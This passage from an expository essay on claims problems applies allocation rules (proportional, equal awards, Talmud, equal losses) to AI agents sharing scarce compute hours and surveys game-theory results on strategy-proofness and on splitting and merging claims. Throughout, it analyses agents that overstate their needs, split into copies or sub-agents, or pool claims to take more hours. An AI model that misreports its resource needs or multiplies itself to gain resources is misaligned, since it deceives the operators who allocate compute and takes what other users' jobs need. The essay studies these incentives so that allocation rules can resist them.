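The other agents have no reason to stay honest while A lies. Under the proportional rule, A's lie cuts C's award to 45.5 hours, and C can raise it to 48 by claiming 120. A larger claim always increases an agent's award under this rule, so each agent does best to claim 120 whatever the others do. If all three claim 120, each gets 40 hours, as they also would under the equal-awards and Talmud rules.

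Compared with honesty, A gains hours under all three rules and C loses them. C loses 26 hours under the proportional rule, 5 under equal awards and 35 under the Talmud rule. B gains 4 hours under the proportional rule and 10 under the Talmud rule but loses 5 under equal awards. The awards add up to 120 hours either way, so overstating shifts hours between agents rather than leaving them all worse off, and A would refuse an agreement to tell the truth.

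The rules differ in how much the agents must overstate their needs to reach an equal split of 40 hours each. Under the proportional rule, the only equilibrium is for all three to claim 120 hours. Under the Talmud rule, any three claims of at least 80 hours form an equilibrium, because half of each claim is then at least 40, so C can report its true need of 110. Under equal awards, claims of 40 are enough, so B and C can both report their true needs and A has to overstate its own by only 10 hours.

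Under equal awards, B would get the same 40 hours for any claim between 40 and 120, so it has no reason to prefer the true one. If B claims 60 hours, the allocator cannot tell whether B needs 60 or picked the number at random.

### Why every rule ends in equal division

Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus (2012), in *A non-cooperative support for equal division in estate division problems*, showed that this outcome is general. In their game, agents choose what to claim, up to a limit that is the same for all of them, and the allocator applies a known rule to the claims. As Thomson points out, the limit is unrelated to what each agent is owed. They proved that every Nash equilibrium gives equal division if the rule hands out the whole supply, gives equal awards for equal claims and satisfies *order preservation of awards*, meaning that an agent with a larger claim never gets a smaller award.

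The theorem covers equilibria in pure strategies, in which each agent settles on one claim instead of choosing at random among several.

Suppose that in some equilibrium an agent got less than 40 of the 120 hours. If it claimed 120 instead, no other agent's claim would be larger, so no other award would be larger either. The largest of three awards that add up to 120 is at least 40, so the agent would have done better by claiming 120, which means the original claims were not an equilibrium. In any equilibrium, then, each agent gets at least 40 hours, and since the three awards add up to 120, each gets exactly 40.

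All three agents claiming 120 is always such an equilibrium, because an agent that lowers its claim then has the smallest claim and gets at most 40.

This argument doesn't depend on the agents' needs or on how strongly the rule favours large claims, as long as the allocations follow the order of the claims. For example, under the rule that serves the largest claim first, A gets all 120 hours instead of 0 if it alone lies, but if every agent lies, each again gets 40.

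Equal treatment is harder to drop. If the allocator serves A before B and B before C, A can claim all 120 hours and get them. But equal division does not require every one of the conditions. Serving the smallest claim first violates order preservation, yet three claims of 40 hours are still an equilibrium, because an agent that raises its claim is served last and gets only the remaining 40 hours.

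Ashlagi and colleagues also tried replacing order preservation with claims monotonicity. Order preservation compares two agents in the same division, while claims monotonicity compares one agent's awards before and after it changes its claim. Equal division still follows with at most three agents, but not necessarily with more.

Monotonicity can be used to argue that all agents receive equal awards in equilibrium, but the argument could break down if raising one agent's claim changes another's award. Take two agents in an equilibrium, and suppose the one with the smaller claim raises it to match the other's. Its award cannot fall, because of monotonicity, and cannot rise, because the original claims were an equilibrium, so it stays the same. The two claims are now equal, so the two awards must be equal as well. If the other agent's award also stayed the same, the two awards must have been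 equal from the start, and the same holds for every pair.

But a monotonic rule can change the other agent's award even when the first agent's stays the same. With three agents, unequal divisions can still be ruled out. Once two agents have matching claims and awards, the third gets what is left, which can be compared with the 40 hours it would get if all three claims matched. With four agents, the match leaves two awards undetermined, and the rule can move hours from one to the other. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore add a condition called *nonbossiness*, under which an agent that changes its claim without changing its own award can't change anyone else's award. With that condition, equal division holds for any number of agents.

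This complication does not matter for the usual rules. The proportional rule and every rule in the TAL-theta family preserve the order of awards, so the main theorem applies to them for any number of agents.

The result depends on agents being free to choose the size of their claims. O'Neill (1982) analysed a game in which the size is fixed and each claimant chooses only which parts of the estate to claim. For compute, the estate could be a schedule of 120 numbered hours. A picks 30 of them, B picks 60 and C picks 110, and agents that pick the same hour split it equally, so each tries to avoid crowded hours. In one equilibrium, A and B share every hour they pick with one other agent, while C has 40 hours to itself and shares the other 70. The awards are 15, 30 and 75 hours, the same as under the Talmud rule.

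That match extends beyond these numbers. Zumer and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Peters and others which implies that the Talmud rule always picks an equilibrium division of this game if no claim exceeds the supply and the supply is at least half of total claims. The agents in O'Neill's game are as selfish as those in the game of Ashlagi and colleagues, but their different needs still affect the division because they cannot change how many hours they ask for.

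### What the allocator loses

If agents always want more hours and can claim any amount without penalty, an allocator that compares rules by how they would divide hours under honest claims is comparing divisions that will not happen. It might choose the Talmud rule to give C 75 hours, or equal awards to let A finish, but either rule will give each agent 40 hours because all three will claim the same amount. Whether the allocator decides to treat hours equally or agents equally therefore makes no difference to the outcome.

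The claims also stop being useful for other decisions operators could base on them, such as how many machines to buy or which jobs to postpone. Honest claims would total 200 hours, but when all three agents claim 120, the total is 360. The agents would make the same claims if their true needs were 10, 20 and 110 hours.

Ashlagi and colleagues read their theorem as support for equal division. They argue that if claims are impossible or difficult to check, the conflict will escalate to the highest possible level, and equal division is the outcome that does not discriminate. This is a reasonable defence if the allocator has no idea who needs what. It is weaker if C's job really requires 110 hours, because equal division then discriminates against C in practice. The theorem establishes that the allocator cannot tell these two situations apart from unverified claims.

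The result depends on agents wanting every hour they can get. *Preference manipulations lead to the uniform rule* (Bochet, Sakai and Thomson, 2024) studies satiable agents who misreport under several families of rules. As the title indicates, their manipulation leads to the equal-awards division, which in the example is 30, 45 and 45. Agents would also calculate differently if overstating had a drawback that offset the marginal gain. The equilibrium prediction applies to agents that work out their best claims, which people and language models do not always do.

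### What the claim ceiling does

Without the ceiling, three claims of 120 would still be an equilibrium under the equal-awards and Talmud rules, because the part of a claim above the supply doesn't affect the awards under either rule.

Under the Talmud rule, an agent that already claims the whole supply gains nothing by claiming more. This follows from the rule's link with coalition games. *On Bankruptcy Game Theoretic Interval Rules* (2013) restates a theorem by Curiel, Maschler and Tijs that a rule can be derived from the coalition game of a claims problem exactly when it ignores the part of any claim that exceeds the supply. The Talmud rule can be derived this way because it picks the game's nucleolus. If B claims 120 hours, meeting B's claim in full would leave nothing for A and C to secure together, and the same is true if B claims 12,000. Both claims produce the same game, so any rule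 derived from the game gives the same awards.

The proportional rule rewards overstatement. If A and C stay honest, B's award approaches 120 hours as its claim grows but never reaches it. If all three agents claim 12,000 hours, each gets 40. If one then raises its claim to 24,000, it gets 60 until the others double their claims too. Without a ceiling on claims there is no equilibrium, because an agent can always get more by claiming more.

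The equal-losses rule is even more vulnerable to overstatement, because an agent can take the whole supply with a finite claim. If B and C are honest, A needs to claim only 230 hours. The common loss is then 110 hours, which leaves B and C with nothing and A with all 120.

Suppliers of scarce goods face the same problem when retailers order more than the suppliers can deliver. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) found that there may be no Nash equilibrium under the proportional rule or under linear allocation, the supply-chain version of equal losses. In those cases a retailer can justify any order above the quantity it wants.

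Agents can race to raise their claims even when each wants only a particular quantity, as the retailers do. In the running example, the three agents need 200 hours in total and the supply is 120, so at least one gets less than it needs, whatever they claim. Under the proportional rule, that agent can always get more by claiming more. Agents with limited needs would therefore keep raising their claims too, although each would stop temporarily whenever its own need was covered.

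A cap on requests stops agents from inflating them without limit. In *Allocation with demand competition*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2017) modelled two competing retailers whose orders could not exceed the supplier's capacity. They found that an equilibrium always exists under proportional allocation, uniform allocation (equal awards) and lexicographic allocation, which serves retailers in order of priority. Behaviour in equilibrium is predictable, but retailers may still order more than they need.

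An allocator might limit lies further by lowering the ceiling. With a ceiling of 60 hours and the proportional rule, A's award rises from 24 hours to 40 if it alone lies, a gain of 16 hours instead of almost 32. But the ceiling also cuts C's honest claim from 110 hours to 60, and when everyone is honest, C gets 48 hours instead of 66. The allocator can defend a ceiling equal to the supply without knowing anyone's need, while any lower ceiling risks treating a large honest claim as a lie.

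Setting a separate ceiling for each agent would do more. Suppose the allocator knows from the task descriptions that A's job needs no more than 60 hours, but knows no such limit for B or C. If every agent claims the most it is allowed, the claims are 60, 120 and 120 hours. The proportional rule then gives 24, 48 and 48 hours, the Talmud rule gives 30, 45 and 45, and equal awards gives 40 each. The choice of rule matters again, but only because the allocator used information from outside the claims.

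## When equal awards makes honest claims the best choice

The agents in the previous section wanted every hour they could get. Suppose that A's job ends after 30 hours, B's after 60 and C's after 110, and that none of them wants hours it cannot use. No agent can then gain by misstating its need under the equal-awards rule. Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that no other rule has this property, wastes no compute and treats all agents alike.

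### Preferences with a single peak

An agent's preferences are *single-peaked* if it likes one amount best, its *peak*, and on each side of the peak prefers amounts closer to it. B's peak is 60 hours, so it prefers 50 hours to 40, and 70 to 80. B could prefer either 50 hours or 75, because they are on opposite sides of its peak.

Sprumont proved that, with single-peaked preferences, the uniform rule is the only rule that is efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof. A division is *efficient* if no other division would make one agent better off without making another worse off. In a shortage, this means only that no agent gets more than its peak. A rule is *anonymous* if swapping two agents' reports swaps their awards and changes nothing else.

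Sprumont considered partners who share a fixed amount of work, each with an ideal workload. If the ideal workloads add up to more than the total, the uniform rule sets a common upper limit, and each partner gets the smaller of their ideal workload and that limit. If they add up to less, the rule sets a common lower limit, and each partner gets the larger of their ideal workload and that limit. When compute is scarce, only the upper limit applies, and it is the cap *α* of the equal-awards rule.

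Strategy-proof rules are rare. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that every strategy-proof voting scheme with more than two alternatives makes one voter a dictator. Single-peaked preferences are one of the known exceptions to this result. Even under a strategy-proof rule, people do not always find their best report. *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) tested four procedures meant to produce the uniform division in a laboratory and found that participants did much better when they got feedback before their reports became binding.

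An agent can leave spare compute hours idle, unlike assigned work. Once it has enough compute, it may therefore be indifferent to extra hours, whereas single-peaked preferences require extra hours to make it worse off. Thomson (2014), in *Fully allocating a commodity among agents with single-peaked preferences*, reviews results on preferences with a flat top instead of a peak. The equal-awards rule remains strategy-proof for agents with these preferences. Stephen Ching and Shigehiro Serizawa showed in 1998 that, if the supply can vary, flat-topped preferences are the largest class of continuous preferences that includes the single-peaked ones and for which some rule is strategy-proof, efficient and satisfies equal treatment.

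Strategy-proofness guarantees that A cannot gain by lying, but A may not lose anything either. If A does not mind holding 10 idle hours, it is no worse off claiming 40 hours instead of 30. B and C then get 40 hours each instead of 45, and 10 hours go to waste. Even a slight dislike of idle hours, for example because A has to account for them, makes 30 its best claim. The calculations below assume this dislike unless otherwise stated.

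### Why a larger claim does not move the cap

An honest A already gets its favourite amount, so it has no use for the 10 hours it could gain by claiming more.

B gets 45 hours and wants 15 more. The cap solves the equation 30 + *α* + *α* = 120, which doesn't include B's claim, so any claim above 45 hours, such as 60 or 120, leaves the cap at 45. If B claims less than 45, it gets only what it claims, and the same is true of C.

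The same reasoning works for any set of claims. An agent below the cap has what it wants. An agent at the cap can lower its award but not raise it, because the cap depends only on how much the agents with smaller claims leave for the rest. Thomson notes that a group also cannot coordinate false claims in a way that makes some members better off without making others in the group worse off.

### Why no other rule will do

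It is harder to prove that only one rule has all three properties. Sprumont starts the proof by fixing the other agents' reports and asking how an agent's award can depend on its own report.

Suppose B could describe its preferences in two ways, both with a peak of 60 hours, and get 40 hours with one description and 50 with the other. An efficient rule keeps both awards at or below 60, so B would always give the second description. A strategy-proof rule must therefore give the same award for both. Only the peak can affect B's award, so the allocator needs to ask only for that number.

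The awards B can get by changing its report must also form an unbroken range. Suppose B's peak were 45 hours and it could get 40 or 50 but nothing in between. The rule would have to give B whichever of the two it preferred. But B could slightly prefer either one with a peak of 45, and the award has to be the same whenever the peak is the same, so such a gap is impossible.

B can therefore reach every award between some lowest amount *a* and some highest amount *b*, and both depend only on the other agents' reports. If B's peak lies between them, B must get its peak. Otherwise it must get whichever end is closer. In symbols, its award is

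*x<sub>i</sub>* = median(*a*, *b*, peak of *i*)

In a shortage, an efficient rule never gives an agent more than its peak, so the formula becomes min(peak, *b*). Each agent therefore has an upper limit, *b*, that it cannot change, as under equal awards. But nothing so far requires the limit to be the same for every agent.

Anonymity removes that freedom, because agents that face the same claims from the others must have the same limit. The limits then follow from the fact that awards must add up to the supply. If all three agents claim 120 hours, each gets 40, so an agent that faces two claims of 120 has a limit of 40. If A instead claims 30, its limit is still 40, so it gets 30 hours, and B and C split the other 90 equally. An agent that faces claims of 30 and 120 must therefore have a limit of 45.

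Next, let B claim 60. It faces claims of 30 and 120, so it gets 45 hours. A now faces claims of 60 and 120, so its limit may have changed. To find the new limit, suppose A claims 120 again. B then faces two claims of 120 and gets 40 hours, which leaves 40 each for A and C. A's limit is therefore 40, so when it claims 30 it gets the full 30. C gets the remaining 45 hours. The same reasoning shows that lowering C's claim from 120 to 110 changes none of the awards. The three properties therefore allow only one division, which is 30, 45 and 45.

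Each property is necessary. Giving every agent 40 hours regardless of claims is strategy-proof and anonymous, but it wastes 10 hours on A. The proportional rule is efficient and anonymous but not strategy-proof. A queue that serves A, then B, then C, giving them 30, 60 and 30 hours, is efficient and strategy-proof but not anonymous. Sprumont also showed that anonymity can be replaced with the requirement that no agent prefer another's award to its own. The queue fails this requirement too, since C would rather have B's 60 hours.

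An allocator might settle for a weaker guarantee of honesty. *Not obviously manipulable allotment rules* (Arribillaga and Bonifacio, 2023) considers rules that only need to prevent *obvious* manipulations. A profitable lie is obvious if its best possible result is better than the best possible result of telling the truth, or if its worst is better than the worst from telling the truth. Many rules prevent such lies, but the proportional and equal-losses rules do not. Under the proportional rule, an honest B gets only 24 hours if both other agents claim 120. If B also claims 120, it never gets less than 40. An agent that does not mind spare hours can see the advantage of lying without guessing what the others will do.

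Even under the weaker test, the allocator has to choose equal awards if it also requires efficiency, consistency and a guarantee that each agent likes its award at least as much as an equal share. *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) shows that only the uniform rule passes the test and meets these three requirements.

### Reaching the same division through false claims

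Satiable agents still have a reason to lie under the other rules, because those rules give some of them less than they need and give more to agents that claim more. The table lists claims that form a Nash equilibrium under each rule. The awards are 30, 45 and 45 hours in every row.

| Rule | A claims | B claims | C claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 30 | 60 | 110 |
| TAL-theta with *θ* = 3/4 | 40 | 60 | 110 |
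| Talmud | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Proportional | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| Equal losses | 105 | 120 | 120 |

Under the proportional rule, the claims add up to 320 hours, so each agent gets 37.5 percent of its claim. A claims 80 hours and gets the 30 it needs. B and C get 45 hours each and would like more, but they have already claimed the maximum allowed.

No other division can be an equilibrium under this rule. An agent with less than it needs always gains by claiming more, so in equilibrium it must already be claiming 120 hours. All agents that fall short therefore make the same claim and get the same award, and no other agent gets more. An agent with more than it needs would lower its claim until it had just enough. So every agent gets either what it needs or a common maximum, which is the equal-awards division.

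The Talmud rule leads to the same result in a different way. A claims 60 hours because the rule gives it half its claim. Total claims are then so large that the rule applies equal awards to half-claims, capping each award at 45 hours. B and C reach the cap with any claim of at least 90 hours, so C could state its true need of 110. B would have to exaggerate, because an honest claim of 60 would get it at most 30 hours.

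Thomson's survey reports his 1990 theorem that the equal-awards division is the only equilibrium division under the equal-losses rule and under a version of the proportional rule. The plain proportional rule is an exception, but it differs from that version only when claims add up to less than the supply. Thomson's model has a built-in claim ceiling because no peak can exceed the supply. Without a ceiling, the proportional and equal-losses rules may have no equilibrium, as Lariviere and Cachon found for retailers. Bochet and colleagues also found that the equal-awards division is the only possible equilibrium division for the families of rules they studied, whatever the agents' true preferences.

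The allocator's choice of rule matters even if the outcome is always the same, because under the proportional rule A can find its best claim only if it knows what the others will claim. If A expects B and C to be honest, it should claim 56.67 hours to get 30. If they instead claim 120 each, that claim gets A only 22.9 hours, and it cannot finish. If A claims 80 while the others are honest, it gets 38.4 hours and wastes 8.4. Under equal awards, A claims 30 and gets 30 in every one of these cases. The allocator also learns A's need from its claim, whereas it learns little from a claim of 80 hours.

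The equilibrium also depends on A's slight dislike of idle hours. If A is indifferent to them, any claim from 80 to 120 hours is equally good for it under the proportional rule. If it claims 120, all three agents get 40, just as they would if each wanted every hour, and A wastes a quarter of its award. A cautious agent that is unsure what the others will claim would have good reason to claim too much, since only a shortfall would hurt it.

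Equal awards can also leave agents stuck with a worse division, though this is less likely, if the allocator insists on handing out all 120 hours even when agents claim less. Suppose each agent claims 40. If A alone lowered its claim to 30, total claims would be 110 hours and the surplus half of the uniform rule would still give A 40. If B or C alone raised its claim, it would get no more than 40. This is an equilibrium because no agent can improve its award alone, but A and B could both do better if A claimed 30 and B claimed 50. Thomson cites a 2007 theorem by Olivier Bochet and Toyotaka Sakai that, for a large family of rules, only the equal-awards division is stable when groups can also change their claims together. The allocator can prevent the problem more simply by leaving unclaimed hours idle, which lets A claim 30 hours and get 30.

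### What honest claims cost

Retailers know better than their supplier how much they can sell, just as agents know their needs better than an allocator. In *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, Cachon and Lariviere (1999) studied a supplier with limited capacity and several retailers. They found that retailers order more than they need under a broad class of allocation rules and exactly what they need under another, but that no rule that makes them honest also maximises their total profit. In a companion paper on specific rules, they found that uniform allocation, unlike the proportional and linear rules, always has a single equilibrium, in which every retailer orders what it wants.

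The equal-awards rule can fall short of the highest possible total because it ignores how much each agent produces per hour. Suppose each GPU-hour, up to an agent's need, produces results worth 1 point for A and B and 3 points for C. The division 30, 45 and 45 produces 210 points. Giving C all 110 hours it needs and A the other 10 would produce 340. The equal-awards division is efficient in Sprumont's sense, because taking hours from A or B would leave that agent worse off, but it produces only 62 percent of the highest possible total.

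An allocator that already knew C's hours were worth more could serve C first. That would still be strategy-proof and produce all 340 points, but it would give up anonymity. If the allocator has to ask the agents, every agent short of hours has an incentive to claim that its hours are worth the most.

The conflict remains even if the value of an hour depends only on need. Suppose the next hour is worth one point to an agent for each hour it still lacks. C's first hour is then worth about 110 points and A's about 30, and the last hour before an agent's need is met is worth almost nothing. The total is highest when the next hour is worth the same to all three agents, which means leaving each of them 26.67 hours short. This equal-losses division is worth about 7,230 points. Equal awards produces 6,075, or 16 percent less.

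Only the equal-losses rule can always maximise this total, and it strongly rewards exaggeration, so no strategy-proof rule can always achieve the maximum. But an allocator that chose equal losses would not achieve it either, because satiable agents would claim 105, 120 and 120 hours and receive 30, 45 and 45. If they reach that equilibrium, the allocator loses nothing by using equal awards instead.

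In Cachon and Lariviere's model, retailers know only their own needs, so they cannot calculate each other's orders as A does when it claims 80 hours. The supplier also chooses how much capacity to build. It may build more under a rule that encourages exaggeration than under an honest one, although the inflated orders make even the larger capacity look too small. Switching to an honest rule can reduce profits for the supplier, for the whole supply chain and even for the retailers. A compute cluster's operator could face a similar choice. Claims of 80, 120 and 120 hours total 320, while honest claims total 200. If the operator buys fewer machines after seeing honest claims, the agents may lose more from the smaller supply than they gain from a better division.

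Like the proportional rule, equal awards can waste compute when jobs are worthless until finished. With awards of 30, 45 and 45 hours, only A finishes, although the supply would cover B's job too. The theorem does not account for this waste because it assumes that every hour up to the peak helps. *The Division Problem under Constraints* (Bergantiños, Massó and Neme, 2013) describes a result by Vikram Manjunath that strategy-proofness and efficiency are incompatible, under various standards of fairness, when agents gain nothing below a minimum amount or above a maximum. An allocator with many all-or-nothing jobs therefore has to give up one of these goals, and equal awards gives up efficiency.

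### When spare hours are useful

For honest claims to be the best choice under equal awards, only agents whose needs are below the cap have to be satiable. Even when every agent wants all the compute it can get, only A, whose need is below the cap, gains by exaggerating.

If A can use every hour it claims, its claim of 120 hours is truthful in Sprumont's terms, because an agent that values every hour has its peak at the whole supply. The rule still gets A to report how much it wants, but not how much its assigned job requires, which is what the allocator hoped to learn.

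A's extra 10 hours are a small loss for B and C, but many small agents can cause a much larger one. Suppose nine agents need 3 hours each and a tenth needs 110. If the nine want no more than that, they take 27 hours and the tenth gets 93. If they can use more, all ten get 12 hours, and the tenth loses 81. An allocator could prevent this by verifying a maximum for each small job, such as the number of chips its program can run on. Bergantiños and colleagues show that equal awards can be capped at such known limits and remain strategy-proof and efficient.

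Preferences can also be irregular below the peak. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (2025) notes that many agents have one best amount, but their satisfaction doesn't fall steadily on both sides of it. In *On strategy-proofness and the salience of single-peakedness*, Chatterji, Massó and Serizawa (2025) studied rules that make honest claims the best choice and never give an agent an amount it likes less than its entitlement. Under some further conditions on the rule, an agent's satisfaction needs to rise steadily only between its entitlement and its peak. If C is entitled to 40 hours, it must never be worse off when its award rises from 40 towards 110. Below 40 hours, its preferences can take any shape as long as it likes 40 better.

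Compute usually meets this condition, because extra hours don't harm an agent that can ignore them. The condition could fail if agents paid for their awards. If 60 hours cost C more than 45 but did not let it reach the next useful stage of its job, C might prefer 45 and understate its need.

### Favours and hoards

A may also want spare hours for another agent. Suppose A claims 40 hours, uses 30 and gives the other 10 to B. B's award falls from 45 hours to 40, but A's gift brings its total to 50. C's award also falls from 45 to 40, so A and B together gain 5 hours at C's expense. Thomson notes that under the uniform rule, agents can't gain by coordinating their lies alone, but they can gain by lying and then making transfers of this kind.

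A gains nothing from the arrangement, since it has 30 useful hours either way, so it needs another motive. The two agents might work for the same owner, or B might return the favour when A is short. An allocator can block the transfer by tying hours to the agent that claimed them and taking back any it leaves unused. An owner that can register extra agents can gain hours even without transfers.

Hoarding works like a transfer to oneself. If A can save 10 hours for tomorrow's job, those hours are not spare, and its true peak today is higher than 30. If awards expired at the end of the day, its peak would return to 30, unless A could run part of tomorrow's job early.

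### Gaining from a rival's shortage

Sprumont's theorem also assumes that agents care only about their own awards. Retailers that compete for customers also care about their rivals' awards, and so would AI agents trading in the same market or racing for the same prize. If A wins by finishing before C, it may benefit from taking hours it cannot use, because leaving C with fewer hours slows C down.

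*Equilibrium Analysis of Capacity Allocation with Demand Competition* (Liu, 2012) models two retailers that sell the same product, so each unit sold by either one lowers the price for both. Suppose the larger retailer can charge 12 minus the total number of units sold, the smaller can charge 9 minus that total, and both get the product for free. With unlimited supply, their best orders are 5 and 2 units. Suppose the supplier has exactly 7 units, so honest orders cause no shortage. The smaller retailer then sells its 2 units at a price of 2 and earns 4.

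If the smaller retailer orders 3.5 units instead, the orders exceed the supply and equal awards gives each retailer 3.5. The total on sale is still 7 units, so the smaller retailer's price stays at 2 and its profit rises to 7. The larger retailer's profit falls from 25 to 17.5. The smaller retailer's price holds because its rival has to sell fewer units. Ordinarily it would not want more than 2 units, because selling more would lower its price.

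Cho and Tang (2014), in *Capacity Allocation Under Retail Competition*, worked out exactly when uniform allocation fails in this way with two or more competing retailers. They also designed a rule, *competitive allocation*, that removes the incentive to inflate orders. It raises average profits for the retailers and for the supply chain, although the supplier can earn less.

Yamamoto (2024), in *A Certain Notion of Strategy Freedom under Retail Competition in Claims Problems*, looks for rules that work whatever form the competition takes. The requirement applies when the supply covers all honest claims. If the others claim their honest amounts, no agent may be able to reduce their awards by claiming more. One rule that satisfies it is *weighted equal awards*:

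*x<sub>i</sub>* = min(*c<sub>i</sub>*, *αw<sub>i</sub>*), with *α* chosen so that the awards add up to *E*

The weights *w<sub>i</sub>* must be proportional to the honest claims. With weights of 5 and 2, the smaller retailer gets 2 of the 7 units even if it orders 3.5, and the larger one still gets its 5.

The allocator must know that ratio in advance, and an estimate is not quite enough. Yamamoto proved that no rule for three or more agents can meet the requirement for every ratio close to a given one, however narrow the margin. At best, a rule can ensure that small errors in the weights have small effects.

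Weighted equal awards can also be useful in an ordinary shortage. With weights of 30, 60 and 110, the rule would divide the 120 hours in proportion to need, giving the agents 18, 36 and 66, and no agent could get more by exaggerating. But to set those weights, the allocator would have to know how the agents' needs compare before receiving any claims.

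## Agents that split into several claimants or merge into one

So far A, B and C have each submitted one claim. C could instead split its need of 110 hours into two claims of 55, from two agents that seem unrelated. The total would still be true, but under some rules C would get more hours. Under other rules, agents gain by pooling their claims as if they were one agent.

Creditors can split into several claimants or merge into one. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos, 1999) mentions banks that pass part of a claim to their subsidiaries and married couples who present themselves as a single creditor. Often only splitting or only merging is possible. For example, married taxpayers who choose between joint and separate returns can merge but not split.

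For software agents, splitting is easier than merging. A bank needs a legal entity for each new claimant, but an agent can copy itself or hand parts of its job to sub-agents that it starts and directs. Some workflows already run hundreds of agents on one job, so ten claims of 11 hours might be an honest description of how C works. The allocator cannot tell from the claims whether C divided its job to finish sooner or to collect more hours. Merging takes more effort because A and B must agree on how to share what they receive.

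### Splitting under equal awards

With one claim per agent, the equal-awards rule gives A 30 hours and B and C 45 each. If C splits into two claimants asking for 55 hours each, all four claimants get 30 hours, since none claims less than that. C then has 60 hours in total, and the extra 15 come from B.

If C splits into ten claimants that each ask for 11 hours, each of the twelve claimants, including A and B, gets 10 hours, so C gets 100 in total. If C splits into 22 claimants that each ask for 5 hours, it gets all 110 hours it needs, and A and B get 5 each.

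B can also split in two. Two claims of 30 hours give it the 60 it needs and leave C with 30. If B and C both split in two, the five claimants get 24 hours each, and A, which did not split, can no longer finish its job.

Equal awards is strategy-proof for satiable agents, but that guarantee covers only the size of a claim and assumes a fixed number of claimants. Each of C's two agents does best by truthfully claiming 55 hours, and the gain comes from having two agents.

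Suppose the allocator accepts claims only in whole hours. Under equal awards, an agent then never does worse by splitting into one-hour claimants, whatever the others do. If all three agents split this way, the 200 claimants get 0.6 of an hour each, so A, B and C get 18, 36 and 66 hours, which is the proportional division. An allocator that chose equal awards so that A could finish would then give it only 18 of the 30 hours it needs. If the allocator accepted fractions of an hour, C could raise its total from 66 hours to about 85 by switching to half-hour claims.

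### Why the proportional rule is immune

Under the proportional rule, C gets 66 hours however it divides its claim. If it splits into two agents that claim 55 hours each, each gets 33, and if it splits into ten that claim 11 each, each gets 6.6. Total claims stay at 200 hours, so every claimant still gets 60% of its claim. A and B likewise get 54 hours between them whether they merge or claim separately.

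O'Neill proved in 1982 that the proportional rule is the only one that resists both splitting and merging, among rules that meet three conditions. The rule must treat equal claims equally, ignore claimants whose claim is zero, and, for at least some claims, not jump when those claims change slightly. De Frutos showed that the result holds without these conditions.

The running example illustrates the proof. If a rule resists both tactics and the agents split their claims into twenty claims of 10 hours, the rule must treat these equal claims equally, so each gets 6 hours. Three of them belong to A, which must get the same total whether it presents them separately or as one claim of 30. A therefore gets 18 hours, and by the same reasoning B gets 36 and C gets 66. Claims that don't divide evenly into equal units lie between claims that do, and making the units smaller rules out every award except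 the proportional one.

A rule cannot avoid this conclusion by treating agents unequally, because favouring certain names gives agents a reason to acquire those names. De Frutos points out that if a rule gives everything to the claimant with the lowest registration number, for example, claimant number 3 could register part of its claim under number 1 and take the whole supply.

The proportional rule is still the only one left when the kinds of splits and mergers are limited. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2003), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, proved this for agents that can merge only in pairs and split only in two. Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022) got the same result for positive rational claims when only identical agents can merge or split. Copies of a program with equal claims would count as identical.

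No efficient and anonymous rule can therefore prevent satiable agents from gaining both by misreporting their needs and by splitting. Equal awards is the only such rule that gives these agents no reason to misreport, but it rewards splitting. The proportional rule removes the gain from splitting but rewards exaggeration.

### Guarding against one tactic

Because splitting is much easier for software, an allocator might settle for a rule that resists splitting, even if it does not resist merging. De Frutos provides a test for this that applies to rules that are consistent, continuous and treat equal claims equally. Under such a rule, a single curve relates every agent's claim to its award, and one number, such as the cap *α* or the common loss *β*, sets the curve's position.

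Under equal awards, the curve rises with the claim up to the cap and then stays flat. A rule whose curve bends downwards like this is immune to merging. Under equal losses, the curve stays at zero until the claim exceeds the common loss and then rises, and this upward bend makes the rule immune to splitting. The proportional rule's curve is a straight line, so the rule is immune to both.

The bend matters when C splits in two under equal awards. If the cap stayed at 45 hours, C's two claimants would together get 90 hours, more than the supply allows, so the cap must fall. A lower cap cannot raise A's or B's award, and the rule still hands out all 120 hours, so C's claimants together get at least as much as C did before splitting.

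The opposite happens under equal losses. With one claim, C bears the common loss of 26.67 hours once and gets 83.33 hours. If C splits its claim in two, it bears the loss twice, which lowers the common loss to 20 hours. A and B each gain 6.67 hours, and C falls to 70.

Equal awards and equal losses are *duals*, meaning that one divides the available hours the way the other divides the shortfall. De Frutos proved that agents cannot gain by merging under a rule exactly when they cannot gain by splitting under its dual.

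Ju (2003), in *Manipulation via merging and splitting in claims problems*, studied splits into two and mergers of two, and found a slightly looser condition for immunity to splitting. A claim must receive at least as much as any two claims that add up to it would receive on the same curve. Every curve that starts at zero and bends only upwards meets this condition, as do some others. Yin, Calleja and Izquierdo Aznar, in *Claims manipulations discriminate between egalitarian rules*, show that equal awards is the only rule that satisfies a strong form of immunity to merging and one further condition.

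A rule that gives agents no reason to split cannot favour small agents. If it gave A a higher percentage of its claim than C, C would have a reason to present itself as several agents of A's size. De Frutos concludes that the consistent rules that resist splitting range from the proportional rule to equal losses. In the example, A therefore gets at most 18 hours and C at least 66. An allocator that wants to favour small jobs needs some other way to stop agents from splitting.

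### The Talmud rule in both directions

The Talmud rule switches from equal awards to equal losses when supply reaches half of total claims, so agents gain by splitting when supply is below that point and by merging when it is above.

A supply of 120 hours is more than half of total claims, and C gets 75 hours with a single claim. If C splits into two claimants of 55, four claimants share the same shortfall of 80 hours. A loses 15, the most it can lose under this part of the rule, and the other three lose 21.67 each. C's two claimants get 33.33 hours each, or 66.67 together. The 8.33 hours C loses by splitting go to B, whose award rises from 30 to 38.33.

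A and B, however, gain by merging. Separately they get 15 and 30 hours. As one agent with a claim of 90, they get 50 hours together instead of 45, and C drops to 70, because each side now gets 40 hours less than it claims. But if A and B divided their 50 hours by the Talmud rule, A would still get 15 and B would get 35, so A would gain only if B agreed to give it a larger share.

When supply falls to 80 hours, both results reverse. The honest awards are now 15, 30 and 35 hours. If C splits in two, its half-claim of 55 becomes two half-claims of 27.5, and the cap falls from 35 to 21.67 hours. C then gets a total of 43.33 hours instead of 35, and the difference comes from B's award. If A and B merge instead, they get 40 hours together instead of 45.

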